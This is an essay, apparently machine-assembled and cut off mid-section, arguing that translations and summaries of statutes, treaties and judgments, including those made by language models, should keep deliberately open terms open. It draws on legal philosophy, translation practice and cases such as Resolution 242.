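# Preserving Deliberate Ambiguity When Language Models Translate or Summarize Laws, Judgments and Treaties

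## What it means for a legal text to be open

Statutes, judgments and treaties often contain words that do not settle every case that will come under them. A law may require a "reasonable" fee without naming a sum. A treaty may contain a phrase that two governments read differently, each with good arguments. Much of this ambiguity is deliberate, because the drafters wanted a court, an agency or later negotiators to decide the point, though some of it comes from careless drafting. Language models now translate and summarize legal texts, and their versions can allow only one reading where the original allowed several. A person who has only the translation or summary cannot tell that the original left the point open.

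An *authoritative text* is one whose wording has legal force, such as a statute, a judgment, a treaty or a resolution of the United Nations Security Council. An *open term* is a word or phrase in such a text that can reasonably be read or applied in more than one way. Lawyers and linguists have many names for the ways a term can be open, and they use them inconsistently. In *Defining Legal Vagueness*, Anesa (2014) examined these names using examples from the EU's 2011 directive on environmental impact assessment and found that they overlap and are sometimes hard to tell apart. The distinctions still matter because a translation can damage each kind of openness in a different way.

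### Kinds of openness

*Ambiguity* means that a term has two or more distinct meanings. In the standard example, a contract for "chicken" led to a lawsuit because the word could mean only young broilers or could also include older stewing hens. Garner's ABA Journal column *Ambiguity in Law* lists five varieties, and this is the simplest, in which one word has two accepted senses. Grammar can also create ambiguity. If a statute punishes people who "knowingly transport, receive or possess" certain items in violation of the act, "knowingly" may govern the whole phrase or only part of it. A name can refer to two things, as when a contract required shipment on the *Peerless* and two ships had that name. The other two varieties depend less directly on the wording. A letter of intent may leave unclear whether the parties have already bound themselves, and a clause that begins "notwithstanding any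 other provision" may leave unclear how much of the rest of the act it overrides.

A term is *vague* when it has one meaning but the boundaries of that meaning are unclear, so that some cases are borderline. The environmental directive requires an assessment of projects likely to have "significant effects on the environment". A motorway qualifies and a garden shed does not, but well-informed people hesitate over projects in between. In a definition by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, which Anesa quotes, people who hesitate over a vague term understand that they do so because of the word's meaning and not because of gaps in their knowledge. Settling a vague term therefore means drawing a line where there was none, and its exact place is always somewhat arbitrary, whereas settling an ambiguous term means picking one of several existing readings.

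*Generality* is less troublesome. A general term leaves details unspecified without creating doubtful cases. Under the same directive, a "project" includes "other interventions in the natural surroundings and landscape", which clearly covers both a canal and a quarry. Nobody has to choose between them, but translating "interventions" as "excavation works" would narrow the rule.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term *open texture* in 1945. However carefully people define a word, a case they did not anticipate may make its application doubtful. Waismann called this the possibility of vagueness, as distinct from vagueness itself. H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known illustration is a rule that bars vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but whoever wrote the rule may never have thought about a toy car with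 an electric motor. An Ontario regulation on bullfrogs is perhaps a better example, because its drafters tried so hard to be exact. It allowed people to take only frogs with a tibia of at least five centimetres. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, whom Anesa cites, asked about a frog with one tibia above the limit and one below it, and about a curved tibia that measures four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape. Anesa discusses the example under vagueness, but "open texture" fits it better, because hardly anyone would have called the rule vague before considering such frogs.

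*Evaluative standards* are words such as "reasonable", "fair" or "adequate", which a reader can apply only by making a value judgement. Article 6 of the directive, for example, requires "reasonable time-frames" for the stages of public participation. Garner insists that "reasonable" is vague, not ambiguous. That is right on the definitions above, though people also disagree about which considerations should count towards reasonableness, as well as how much is enough. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that contested concepts of this sort need not be vague. He argued that people hold rival conceptions of them, and that a legal dispute about them still has one right answer. This disagreement matters less for translation than for legal philosophy, because even if there is one right answer, the law does not appoint the translator to give it.

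Finally, a text can be *silent*, as when a statute grants a right of appeal but sets no deadline. Incomplete lists come close to this. The directive requires an assessment of effects on "human beings, fauna and flora". Anesa points out that bacteria are neither fauna nor flora, and the list doesn't show whether the drafters left them out on purpose.

A term can be both ambiguous and vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "harmful". The word is ambiguous because harm may be physical, emotional or reputational. Even if a reader takes it to mean emotional harm, it is still vague because many cases of distress are borderline. A translation can therefore remove one kind of openness and keep the other, which makes the loss harder to spot.

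### Chosen, accidental and merely apparent openness

*Deliberate openness* is openness that the drafters chose or knowingly accepted. Garner would limit it to vagueness, which is often useful, and treats ambiguity as "invariably" a disease of legal drafting. This is sound advice for writing a contract, but it is too strict as a description of all authoritative texts. Diplomats sometimes settle on an ambiguous phrase because no clear one would have won enough votes, as many readers believe they did in Security Council Resolution 242 on Israeli withdrawal.

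A drafting slip is openness that nobody intended or noticed. The parties to the *Peerless* contract presumably did not know that there was a second ship. The wording alone seldom shows whether a term is open by choice or by accident. In the case of the bacteria, one would have to look at the drafting history, and even that might not help. A translation that closes an accidentally open term without saying so misleads the reader just as much as one that closes a deliberately open term. When the openness is deliberate, the translation also undoes a decision that somebody made, perhaps after months of bargaining.

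Many words with several dictionary meanings are not open, because the context leaves only one that fits. The directive's list of industrial projects includes "coke ovens". "Coke" has other senses, but under the heading "mineral industry" and next to "dry coal distillation", it can only mean the fuel. A translator who picks the word for the fuel settles nothing the drafters left open. Gur-Arieh and colleagues exclude such cases from their study for the same reason.

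There is no sharp line between cases like the coke oven and truly open terms. Lawyers usually call a text ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable interpretation, but, as Garner observes, "reasonable" is itself vague. Courts also have reasons to find a text clear. In a criminal case, a finding of ambiguity may oblige the court to favour the defendant. Garner describes a familiar sequence in which a trial court, an appeal court and the highest court each declare a provision unambiguous but give it three different meanings. Persistent disagreement among careful readers is some evidence that a term is open, though not proof, since judges can be mistaken. A model's confident translation or summary is not evidence that the term has only one reasonable meaning.

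### One clause, three outputs

An invented clause will serve as the running example:

> The operator shall notify the authority of a serious incident without undue delay.

The clause contains nearly every kind of openness in one short sentence. "Without undue delay" is an evaluative standard with vague edges, because it allows some delay and someone has to judge how much the circumstances excuse. "Serious" may refer to the harm an incident did or the harm it nearly did, and either way it is a matter of degree. "Notify" is general, since a letter, a telephone call and a web form would all do. The clause does not specify whether the delay begins at the incident itself or when the operator learns of it.

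Suppose three models summarize the clause. One produces "Operators must report serious incidents to the authority without undue delay." This summary uses a plainer verb, keeps the duty the same, and leaves open how long a delay is too long, as the drafters did.

Another produces "Operators must report serious incidents to the authority within 24 hours." This is easier to follow, but the deadline can be stricter or more lenient than the law. An operator who spends thirty hours making a burning plant safe before reporting would miss it, yet may have complied with the law. One who waits twenty-three hours for no reason may have broken the law despite reporting within the summary's deadline. A court or the authority might one day adopt 24 hours as a rule of thumb, but until then the figure has no legal basis.

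The last model produces "Operators should notify the authority of serious incidents in good time." This summary adds openness. "Shall" imposed a duty, while "should" may express a duty or only advice. "In good time" also drops the idea that a delay needs an excuse, so an operator could think a report is early enough if it arrives before the next inspection.

The 24-hour summary is an example of *silent resolution*, in which a translation or summary settles an open term without telling the reader. People do this as well as language models. If the summary had added that the clause gives no figure and that 24 hours is one cautious reading, it would still have offered a resolution, but not a silent one, and the reader could have questioned it.

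Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a related but broader term, "ambiguity collapse", for any case in which a model processes a term with several legitimate interpretations and produces only one, bypassing the ways people normally argue over meaning. It covers a model that ranks job applicants as "qualified" as well as one that summarizes a statute. They do not regard every such choice as harmful, since a model often has to pick one reading to be useful. They give three reasons for treating models differently from people who make the same choice. Models are cheap and always available, so their habits spread widely; users may be more inclined to take the output as final; and there is usually no identifiable author, written reasoning or right of appeal. They argue for these differences but do not measure them, though the lack of an appeal is hard to dispute.

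### How a model produces a translation or a summary

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It uses the source text, the user's instruction and the output so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the output and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, then adjust them further towards answers that people rate as helpful. Suppose a summary has reached "Operators must report serious incidents to the authority", and the next word is "without" with a probability of 0.7 and "within" with a probability of 0.2 (the figures are invented). If the software picks "within", a period of time almost has to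 follow. "24 hours" is likely because it occurs in real laws, such as the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, which sets a 24-hour limit beside the words "without undue delay". The procedure has no step that distinguishes choosing a word from deciding a point of law. The model can add a note on the open term, but only if such a note is a likely continuation, for instance because the user asked for one.

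Dedicated translation engines work similarly but have narrower training. According to *Efficiency-enhancing measures*, a page about the language services of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the engines used there learn from huge collections of sentences paired with their translations, and weigh possible matches by probability, grammar and context.

### Official use in 2025 and 2026

Courts and international bodies already use these tools on authoritative texts, mostly to help human translators. The legal translation service of the Court of Justice of the European Union produced 1,385,796 pages in 2025, according to the Court's *Annual management report 2025* (2026), though that figure covers all its output, not just machine-translated pages. The Court's lawyer-linguists, translators with legal training, have two machine translation engines in their software, the EU's own eTranslation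 and the commercial DeepL Pro. Humans verify what the engines produce, and the Court calls for careful monitoring where a text has legal effects. It is harder to say how well the monitoring works, because in 2025 the Court was only beginning to look for objective ways to assess machine-produced translations. It was also testing Curia AI Brain, an in-house tool that runs on large language models, in selected chambers and departments, and planned to give all staff access in 2026.

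A translation made at the European Commission can become law. All language versions of an EU law are equally valid, so each is an *authentic version*, meaning that the legislature gave it legal force. Law-making accounts for 57% of what the Commission's translation department translates. Its translators may use machine output or ignore it, and in-house staff check the work of outside contractors. The machine translation engine eTranslation delivered 890 million pages in 2025, up from 19 million in 2017, while the department produces a little over two million pages a year. Most of the engine's output must therefore go to other users, who receive it unedited. The Commission also offers public administrations and small businesses a free summarizing tool, eSummary. In July 2026, its translation department released an open language model that it had trained on the multilingual texts of the EU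 institutions (Slator, 2026).

Canada's practice is similar. Under the Federal Court's *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI tools assist but do not replace the language specialists who translate the court's decisions. A quality control system is meant to ensure that each translation reflects the original reasons and outcome. This is a sensible test, but a translation could pass it and still narrow a phrase that the judge left open. United Nations translators work in eLUNa, an interface that combines earlier translations with machine translation. The United Nations' *Documentation Division* translates Security Council and General Assembly papers into the six official languages.

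The *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), has the fullest count of digital and AI tools in national courts. It lists 176 tools, mostly European, including 51 new in 2025. Five of the new tools record, transcribe or translate, while 33 support decisions, a category that includes tools for summarizing texts. Judges in these courts may therefore encounter a model's reading of an open term more often in a summary than in a translation. CEPEJ also found that countries have no systematic way to collect data on how the tools affect the courts' work.

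## Why drafters leave terms open, and whether that should be kept

The reason a term was left open partly determines how much a reader loses when a translation or summary settles its meaning. Drafters have at least four reasons to leave a point undecided, and one phrase often serves several of them.

### Reasons for leaving a point open

People who disagree may choose words that each side can accept. Diplomats call this *constructive ambiguity* and usually credit the term to Henry Kissinger. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, the UN Security Council demanded that Israel withdraw to the lines of 22 October, which would have ended its encirclement of an Egyptian army. Israel refused. In November, Kissinger helped mediate an agreement to begin discussions "to settle the question of the return to the October 22 positions", as part of a wider separation of forces under UN auspices. Egypt read this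 as a demand that Israel go back to those lines, while Israel read it as a promise to negotiate a separation of forces, with no specific duty to return to them. So both governments could sign, and the talks continued.

Legislatures also leave terms open when they cannot agree. While bargaining over the Civil Rights Act of 1991, members of the US Congress dropped explicit provisions on retroactivity and wrote only that the act would take effect on enactment. This left open whether it covered pending cases, and federal courts split on the question. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the US Supreme Court inferred from the record that the legislators had "agreed to disagree", and had to decide the question itself. Vague wording may not win wider agreement in general. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) found no broader support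 for more ambiguous statements in two large public discussions, but those were not negotiations in which a text needed each side's consent.

Drafters also leave points open so that someone closer to the facts can decide them. The Supreme Court's second judgment in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1955) ordered the desegregation of public schools "with all deliberate speed". The philosopher David Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, quotes Chief Justice Earl Warren's later explanation that there were so many obstacles that the justices could hope only for steady progress. Lower courts then had to judge, district by district, what was fast enough. Many southern districts used the latitude to delay for years, which shows that leaving a term open can also do harm.

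Drafters sometimes leave a term open because they cannot foresee all the conduct it should cover. Australian law forbids businesses to engage in "misleading or deceptive" conduct, and the legal scholar Dan Meagher points out in *Does the Australian Constitution Preclude a Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine?* (2025) that legislators often cannot know in advance what forms such conduct will take. The same is true of tax avoidance, where a closed list of forbidden schemes would also show taxpayers which schemes were still available.

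The last reason is that deciding everything in advance would take too much work. Under Britain's Children and Young Persons Act 1933, it is an offence to neglect or abandon a child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering. The act sets no minimum age for staying home alone or for babysitting. In *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, Soames (2010) considers replacing "neglect" with a list of specific behaviour. Neglect depends on meals, safety, medical care, schooling, affection and much else, and strength in one respect can partly make up for weakness in another. Soames suspects that drafters would find the task "stupefying at best", even if they covered only cases on which more than 90% of people agree. The finished list would still miss much of what the law is meant to achieve.

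### The argument for preservation

These reasons support an argument that translations and summaries should keep open terms open:

1. The drafters left the term open, and its openness has legal effect.
2. Settling the term belongs to a designated body, such as a court, an agency or a later round of negotiators.
3. Readers rely on the translation or summary in place of the source.
4. So whoever renders the text should pass the openness on.

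In the incident-reporting example, the authority and the courts decide which delays are "undue". An operator who has only the summary will rely on it when planning, so the summary's writer should not give the deadline as "within 24 hours".

The conclusion follows only if the translator or summarizer also has no authority to settle the point, and if keeping it open does not burden the reader too much. In most cases it is easy to show that they lack this authority, but the burden on the reader is a real difficulty.

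### Openness without proof of intent

One objection is that nobody can tell whether the drafters meant to leave a term open. Records of negotiations are often missing or secret, and a parliament of several hundred people may have no single intention.

In *Further Contribution of the United States on Improving Flexibility and Member Control* (2005), a paper for talks on reforming dispute settlement at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the United States accepted that negotiators sometimes use constructive ambiguity on purpose, as a placeholder where they need further talks. But it held that WTO adjudicators establish ambiguity by examining the text under the usual rules of treaty interpretation, with "no separate requirement to establish the intent behind or reason for the ambiguity".

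The paper is a communication from the United States, as its first page states. The translation scholar Fernando Prieto Ramos (2011), in *El traductor como redactor de instrumentos jurídicos*, attributes it to the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body, whose name is on the same page. It was a proposal by one member that wanted to restrain WTO adjudicators, and it has no authority as a ruling. Its reasoning is still good. Members accepted the wording for different reasons, some wanting stricter rules and others weaker ones, so the wording is the only thing they all agreed to. Prieto Ramos extends the point to translators, who likewise need not establish why a term is ambiguous.

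The paper also contains a drafting error. The original said that adjudicators "should use" a provision with two plausible meanings to uphold a claim, even if this ruled out one of the meanings. The United States meant the opposite, and a WTO correction two days later supplied the missing "not". The US Trade Representative's copy also lacks the word. Someone who read only that sentence would have found it clear and got the American position backwards. The surrounding paragraphs reveal the mistake because they oppose any filling of gaps by adjudicators. "Examining the text" therefore has to mean examining the whole text, for a translator as much as for a judge.

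It is better, then, to restate the opening premise to require only that the term is open on a careful reading. But if the drafters never chose the openness, respect for their choice is no reason to preserve it, and the argument rests instead on the claim that somebody else has the job of settling the term.

### Who may settle the term

Soames gives an everyday example of why that matters. After a series of assaults, a town council makes it an offence for schoolchildren to accept rides from strangers. Susan, a teenager, accepts a lift from an elderly woman who is a borderline case of a stranger, because Susan has nodded to her around town but never spoken to her. A police officer might let Susan go, reasoning that the council did not mean people like this driver. If other officers consistently did the same, they would change the law in practice. Or the officer might arrest Susan and leave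 the question to a court, which would consider the council's purpose and probably acquit her.

On Soames's account, the court would then be making law, since the ordinance had not settled the question. He regards this as legitimate because the court defers to what the council was trying to achieve. If a translator had rendered "strangers" as "people to whom the child has never spoken", Susan would plainly be guilty under the translation. The translator would have made new law for everyone who relies on that version, without hearing Susan and without any of the limits on a court.

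It is not always clear which body has the authority to fill gaps. In the 2005 paper, the United States insisted that WTO members had never asked adjudicators to do so, and that only further negotiation could. South Centre (2013), an intergovernmental body of developing countries, observed that "constructive vagueness" in the agreements gives adjudicators more room to interpret them. According to *Arrested Norm Development*, a study of the WTO, the members collectively gave little guidance, and the adjudicators supplied their own. In the backlash, the United States blocked the selection of new members of the WTO's Appellate Body, which lost the quorum it needs to decide appeals.

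Neither side in the WTO quarrel thought translators had the power to settle a disputed term, so the quarrel doesn't undermine the claim that this power belongs to a designated body. If anything, a translator who settles the term does more damage here, because the translation takes the decision away from both bodies that claim it.

### Whether openness is worth keeping

A more radical objection is that vagueness serves no purpose in law. The philosopher Roy Sorensen argued this in *Vagueness Has No Function in Law* (2001), which Lanius reconstructs and attacks. Sorensen distinguishes cases that are unclear only until someone investigates from "absolute borderline cases", which would stay unclear whatever anyone found out. In an abstract on a University of Pennsylvania page, he imagines that bail of three million dollars for Michael Jackson in 2004 was a borderline case of "excessive bail",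 so that nobody could know whether it was excessive. Ordinary people can leave the question open, but a judge has to rule. Sorensen concludes that vagueness makes judges lie, because they must assert something without believing it.

He also thinks delegating such cases is pointless. Legislatures gain by postponing questions that a court can later investigate, but where there is nothing to discover, the court is no better placed than the legislature was.

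Lanius replies that a verdict not only reports what the law already was but also declares a person's legal position and, in a hard case, makes new law, so a judge need not pretend to have found a hidden answer. Hrafn Asgeirsson, whom Lanius cites, replies on delegation that when there is no fact about whether the bail is excessive, the judge can ask whether it *should count* as excessive, and can answer with more information and less effort than a legislature working in advance. This seems right. Lanius's own use of the *Brown* judgment is weaker. He argues that the Supreme Court could in theory have worked out every resolvable case beforehand, so only true vagueness can explain its choice of words. In practice the Court could not have done this in 1955, and Sorensen's account explains the phrase well enough.

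Soames concedes part of Sorensen's point by accepting that much of the value of "neglect" comes from its generality and its many dimensions, and only some from its borderline cases. This concession is important for a philosopher of vagueness, but it gives little support to a translator who wants to make the word more precise. Replacing "neglect" with "leaving a child under ten alone" removes the generality along with the borderline cases, so the translation no longer covers a twelve-year-old whose parents provide no food.

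Endicott defends vague laws but acknowledges their drawbacks. A parent who wants to hire a thirteen-year-old babysitter can't tell from a law against "neglect" whether that is allowed, whereas an age limit would settle it. Sincere and competent judges may also apply a word such as "reasonable" on such incompatible principles that their decisions no longer look like applications of one standard. He argues that precision can be worse, because exact thresholds are themselves arbitrary and exact rules cannot regulate some activities at all. In his doctoral thesis, Endicott (1997) had already argued that vagueness cannot be eliminated from law.

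American courts refuse to enforce some vague laws. Under the *void-for-vagueness* doctrine, a statute is invalid if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police, prosecutors and judges to define the offence. Meagher traces the requirement of fair notice to the constitutional guarantee of due process, and the rule against arbitrary enforcement mainly to the separation of powers. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), as Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site explains, the Supreme Court gave a third reason, which is that people who fear a vague law avoid anything it might cover and so say less than they are free to say. Soames sees the same reaction as an advantage in other settings. If a college tells its departments to cut their budgets as far as they can or lose their graduate programmes, the richer ones may cut more than any fixed target would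 have required. This caution is useful when it reduces waste or child neglect, but harmful when it limits political speech.

The doctrine therefore counts against vagueness chiefly in criminal law and limits on speech. Even there, courts often save a statute by reading it narrowly. Mannheimer (2020), in *Vagueness as Impossibility*, calls this a contradiction, because the doctrine is supposed partly to prevent courts from having too much power. Australia's High Court rejected the doctrine altogether in *Brown v Tasmania* (2017) because the Australian constitution has no due process clause. Judges there must give an unclear statute a meaning instead of striking it down.

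In both countries, it is the courts' job to remedy a law that is too vague, which is a reason for a translation to preserve the vagueness. A defendant who reads a precise translation of a vague criminal statute may never learn that the statute could be challenged as vague.

### What readers need

The claim that readers rely on the translation or summary holds in some settings but not others. A lawyer-linguist revising a machine draft has the original on the same screen. But most people who need a translation cannot read the source, and people generally read a summary to avoid reading the full text. Prieto Ramos quotes a Chilean delegate who told the WTO in 2002 that Chile's parliament had approved the Spanish version of the WTO agreements and that the country applied it as national law. The delegate worried that this version might differ from what members had negotiated. The Spanish text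 is authentic, so Chile was not relying on a mere translation, but the case shows how completely one language version can displace the others.

Tax guidance offers an example closer to an ordinary reader's situation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe research by Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky on the US Internal Revenue Service's Interactive Tax Assistant, an automated tool in which taxpayers answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". Taxpayers may act on the result and later learn that courts disagree about the deduction, or that they were never entitled to it. These examples do not show how often people check such answers against the law.

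The most practical objection to keeping terms open is that lay readers need an answer. "You must not neglect your child" is a faithful summary of the 1933 act, but it doesn't help a parent who wants to know whether they can leave their child home alone on a Saturday night. Likewise, the operator of a damaged plant wants to know when to call the authority.

A summary can help these people without settling the law for them. Endicott's examples cover most of what the parent needs. Leaving a newborn alone all day is neglect, and leaving a fifteen-year-old alone for a few hours is not. The summary can give both examples, explain that the act sets no ages for the cases in between, and name who would decide. It can also recommend a cautious age if it labels this as advice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose something similar for borderline questions, a short explanation of why the case could be decided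 either way.

A summary that flagged every open term in a long statute would be about as hard to read as the statute. Soames's paper opens with an anecdote that suggests how to choose which terms to flag. A benefits officer asked if his children were young enough for his insurance, and he replied that both were over 21. The officer called this too vague, because the policy could cover children up to 26. The same answer would have been precise enough for someone who wanted to know if the children could vote. Whether a remark is too vague, in this everyday sense, depends on the question. A summary for plant operators should therefore flag "without undue delay", but a survey of which countries require incident reports at all need not.

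Some documents have to be definite. Meagher reports that the Supreme Court of New South Wales invalidated COVID-19 lockdown fines because the penalty notices did not clearly specify the offence, as the governing statute required. But officials who can issue a fine also have the power, and the duty, to specify what it is for, while a summarizer has no power to settle what a legal text leaves open.

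The objection still leaves a duty not to settle an open term without telling the reader. This duty is weaker than a ban on offering any interpretation. It suits summaries better than treaty translations, where the translator can seldom add an explanation and works under a stricter rule.

### When a model makes the choice

The argument so far applies whether or not a machine is involved, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that language models add risks of their own. They call a model's reduction of several legitimate interpretations to one "ambiguity collapse", and argue that it can do harm at the levels of process, output and ecosystem.

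Harm to the *process* occurs when people lose the chance to work a question out, or lose authority over it. In *Snell*, a US insurance dispute, the outcome depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom tested the word's ordinary meaning on ChatGPT. A model's output was yes or no depending on the prompt, with a tidy explanation each time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the assumption that there is one correct answer to look up, whereas critics usually complain that such answers are unreliable. A judge would normally compare definitions, weigh policy and publish reasons that an appeal court could reject. If the meaning comes from a model instead, some of the courts' power to decide it passes to the company that trained the model.

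At the level of *output*, readers lose sight of the other interpretations, or of the fact that a case was borderline. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", because a new law prohibited such books. The Bible is clearly a borderline case, but a yes or no hides the difficulty. It also hides a value judgement, because the answer looks like a fact about the book.

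*Ecosystem* harms build up over many uses. If a translator picks one reading of a phrase with several meanings and later editions copy it, that reading may become standard. Different models may all produce the same reading and displace the others, or they may give different groups different readings of a word that those groups believe they understand the same way. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also warn of "coalition fracture", in which a model gives a precise meaning to a term whose vagueness was holding an agreement together. A version of the 1973 agreement that stated Egypt's reading as a plain duty to withdraw would have had this effect.

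The taxonomy helps readers know what to look for, but it does not establish how common or serious the harms are. Some of the harms are also incompatible, since models cannot both converge on one reading of a given term and differ across several. Finding out which they do requires testing.

One objection is that people settle open terms all the time. The officer who waves Susan on does so, as does every adviser who tells a client to report within a day. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept this and base their argument on the differences already described in scale, apparent finality and the chance to contest a decision.

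The argument from scale is strong where models share a habit, because a widely used engine can narrow the same phrase in every document that contains it, whereas a careless translator affects only the texts they translate. The argument that people treat a model's answer as final is more doubtful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say only that people are "perhaps" more likely to treat human answers as material for their own thinking, and a printed official translation looks at least as final as a chatbot's reply.

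The missing procedures matter most, though they do not distinguish machines from people as clearly as the argument suggests. Readers of a treaty seldom know who translated it and cannot appeal against the translator, so they depend on the institution for protection. Prieto Ramos describes how international organizations normally have a second person revise the translation of an agreement, encourage translators to consult staff who know the negotiations, and leave the final text to the delegates. A model's draft that goes through the same steps has much the same protection, provided that the reviser checks for open terms that the draft has closed as well as for errors. A summary that goes straight to a plant operator has none of this protection, whether a model or a hurried colleague wrote it.

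## What legal translators do with an ambiguous source

Legal translators' usual rule, as Prieto Ramos states it for treaties, is to convey the same degree of ambiguity as the source, without removing any on their own initiative or adding any. He uses "ambiguity" broadly, so the rule also covers vague wording.

An 1885 peace agreement between France and Madagascar shows why adding ambiguity is also a fault. The French text said that the French government would "represent" Madagascar in all its foreign relations, meaning France would decide the island's foreign policy. The Malagasy version used *hitandrina*, to watch over or take care of, which Parent (2009) calls a euphemism in *On Ambiguity and Incongruity of Terms in Translations of International Treaties*. The two versions had equal force, and a Malagasy reader could have taken the clause as an offer of help, but Madagascar became a French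 protectorate.

In *Legal Translation and Translation Theory*, Šarcevic argues that legal translators should not reshape a text to suit its new readers, as some theorists allow. All the authentic versions of a treaty or statute make up one instrument, and courts should apply every version in the same way. Because versions in different languages seldom mean exactly the same thing, she says translators should aim for equal legal effect and, above all, for what the lawmakers or the parties intended. If the parties intended to leave a point open, it has to be open in every language. *Translation at the United Nations as Specialised Translation* (Cao and Zhao, 2008) cites a 1997 book in which she warned that translators who clarify a compromise may upset its balance and misrepresent the parties' intent.

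Scholars disagree about whether translators interpret the law. Šarcevic holds that they must understand the source but not interpret it in the legal sense. Prieto Ramos thinks this view, which many lawyers share, misunderstands translation, since nobody can translate a meaning without first working it out. Kusik (2025) adds a middle position, that translators and lawyers both interpret but in different ways. The disagreement makes little practical difference for open terms, because both Šarcevic and Prieto Ramos expect translators to understand the legal effect of the source, and neither allows them to improve on the source.

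### From finding an open term to referring it

In the first step of Prieto Ramos's procedure, the translator notices that a term is open, decides what kind of openness it has and judges how far it extends. Openness is easy to miss because a fluent reader often settles on one meaning without noticing the others.

*Dealing with source text ambiguities*, an editor's account in MultiLingual, describes four translations of a sentence from an insurance company's training course, "All meetings and telephone conversations of any substance must be documented." The Italian and Spanish translators took "of any substance" to mean "on any subject". The German translator wrote that staff must document all important meetings and calls, and the Portuguese translator wrote calls of any level of importance, which covers nearly all of them. Each translation read well by itself, and the editor found the problem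 only after placing the four side by side. A deadline left no time to ask the client. The same comparison would work for a statute, and it requires no theory of ambiguity.

Next, the translator reads the term by the legal rules of interpretation, which for treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Anyone interpreting a treaty starts from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They turn to the negotiating records to confirm that meaning, or to determine it if the first reading leaves it ambiguous, obscure or absurd. Prieto Ramos concludes that a translator should study the whole treaty and the law around it, consult the records where they exist, find out how the competent court or panel has read similar words, and compare any versions colleagues have already produced.

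Earlier drafts can mislead, however. In August 2008 Russia and Georgia accepted a French-brokered ceasefire, whose last point promised international talks. A draft had mentioned the "future status" of the breakaway Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. According to the French president, whom Parent cites, the parties dropped those words at Georgia's request. The final French text mentions only security and stability, but the Russian version still contained "future status", and Russia's foreign minister insisted that the presidents had approved that wording in Moscow. If the French account is right, the parties had agreed to leave out the question of status, and the Russian text was contrary to that agreement. Parent gives much weight to a change of preposition, from security "in" the regions to security "for" them, but the words about status surely mattered more.

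The Vienna rules help a translator discard readings that no lawyer would accept. But they are mainly for people who must reach a single answer, and a translator who applied them fully would settle the term's meaning. The sensible place to stop is at a list of the remaining readings. Prieto Ramos does not say this explicitly, but his rule implies it.

The translator then asks what legal effect each remaining reading would have. An ambiguous pronoun may be a trivial flaw in one clause but determine who bears an obligation in another. Because translators work to tight deadlines, they can use these differences to decide which ambiguities to spend time on. In the incident-reporting clause, a translator need not worry much about whether "notify" includes a telephone call, but should think hard about "without undue delay".

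The translator then looks for an equally open form. One French option is *sans retard injustifié*, "without unjustified delay", which preserves the question of whether the operator had an excuse. Another is *dans les meilleurs délais*, roughly "as soon as possible", which the French version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation uses where the English version has "without undue delay". This phrase is just as vague about the number of hours, but it doesn't raise the question of an excuse. A translator who checked only whether the French contained a deadline would miss the difference.

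If no form fits, the translator refers the question to somebody else. Prieto Ramos recommends coordinating with translators into the other languages and with specialist departments, alerting language service managers when the matter is political, and sometimes going to the chair of the negotiating committee. The drafters are more likely to change the original if the question is raised early.

### What the UN and the EU tell their translators

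In *Translation*, a web page about its language services, the United Nations describes some diplomatic wording as "deliberately obscure or ambiguous" and concludes that translating such wording takes superior skill. It says translators must know a document's political nuances and convey its tone as well as its meaning. The page doesn't explain what to do when a phrase has no equivalent in the other language.

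Cao and Zhao, the latter a UN translator in Geneva, say more directly that translators of negotiated texts should not try to clarify vague or ambiguous wording. But many UN drafters write in English as a second language, so a translator often cannot tell a hard-won compromise from a clumsy sentence. Under Prieto Ramos's rule, the translator does not need to know which it is, because what counts is how open the wording is. The distinction still matters when the translator refers a question to the drafter, who may be glad to hear about a slip but much less happy to have a compromise reopened.

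The EU's best-known guidelines are for drafters. Robinson (2014), in *Making EU Legislation Clearer*, traces them from a 1993 resolution, which called for "unambiguous" wording, to a 1998 agreement that laws should be clear, simple and precise. The *Joint Practical Guide* that followed warns drafters that even slight ambiguity in the original may lead to mistranslations. This approach treats ambiguity as a defect to remove before translation begins. That is good advice for accidental ambiguity, but it doesn't help with a phrase that is ambiguous because the member states could agree on nothing clearer.

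The EU's lawyer-linguists make sure that all 24 language versions have the same legal effect. They used to do this at the end, when they could change little in the original. They now join while the policy is still under discussion and can suggest better drafting. This gives them a second chance to notice an open term, when they may still be able to ask what the negotiators want.

### Resolution 242

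The best-known case of translators failing to keep a phrase as open as its source is UN Security Council Resolution 242, though they may not have been free to prevent it. In the war of June 1967, Israel occupied the Sinai Peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. On 22 November, the Council unanimously adopted the resolution, which Britain had drafted. It called for a lasting peace based on two principles. The first was the "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict", and the second was an end to the state of war and respect for every state's right to live within "secure and recognized boundaries". The preamble stressed "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war".

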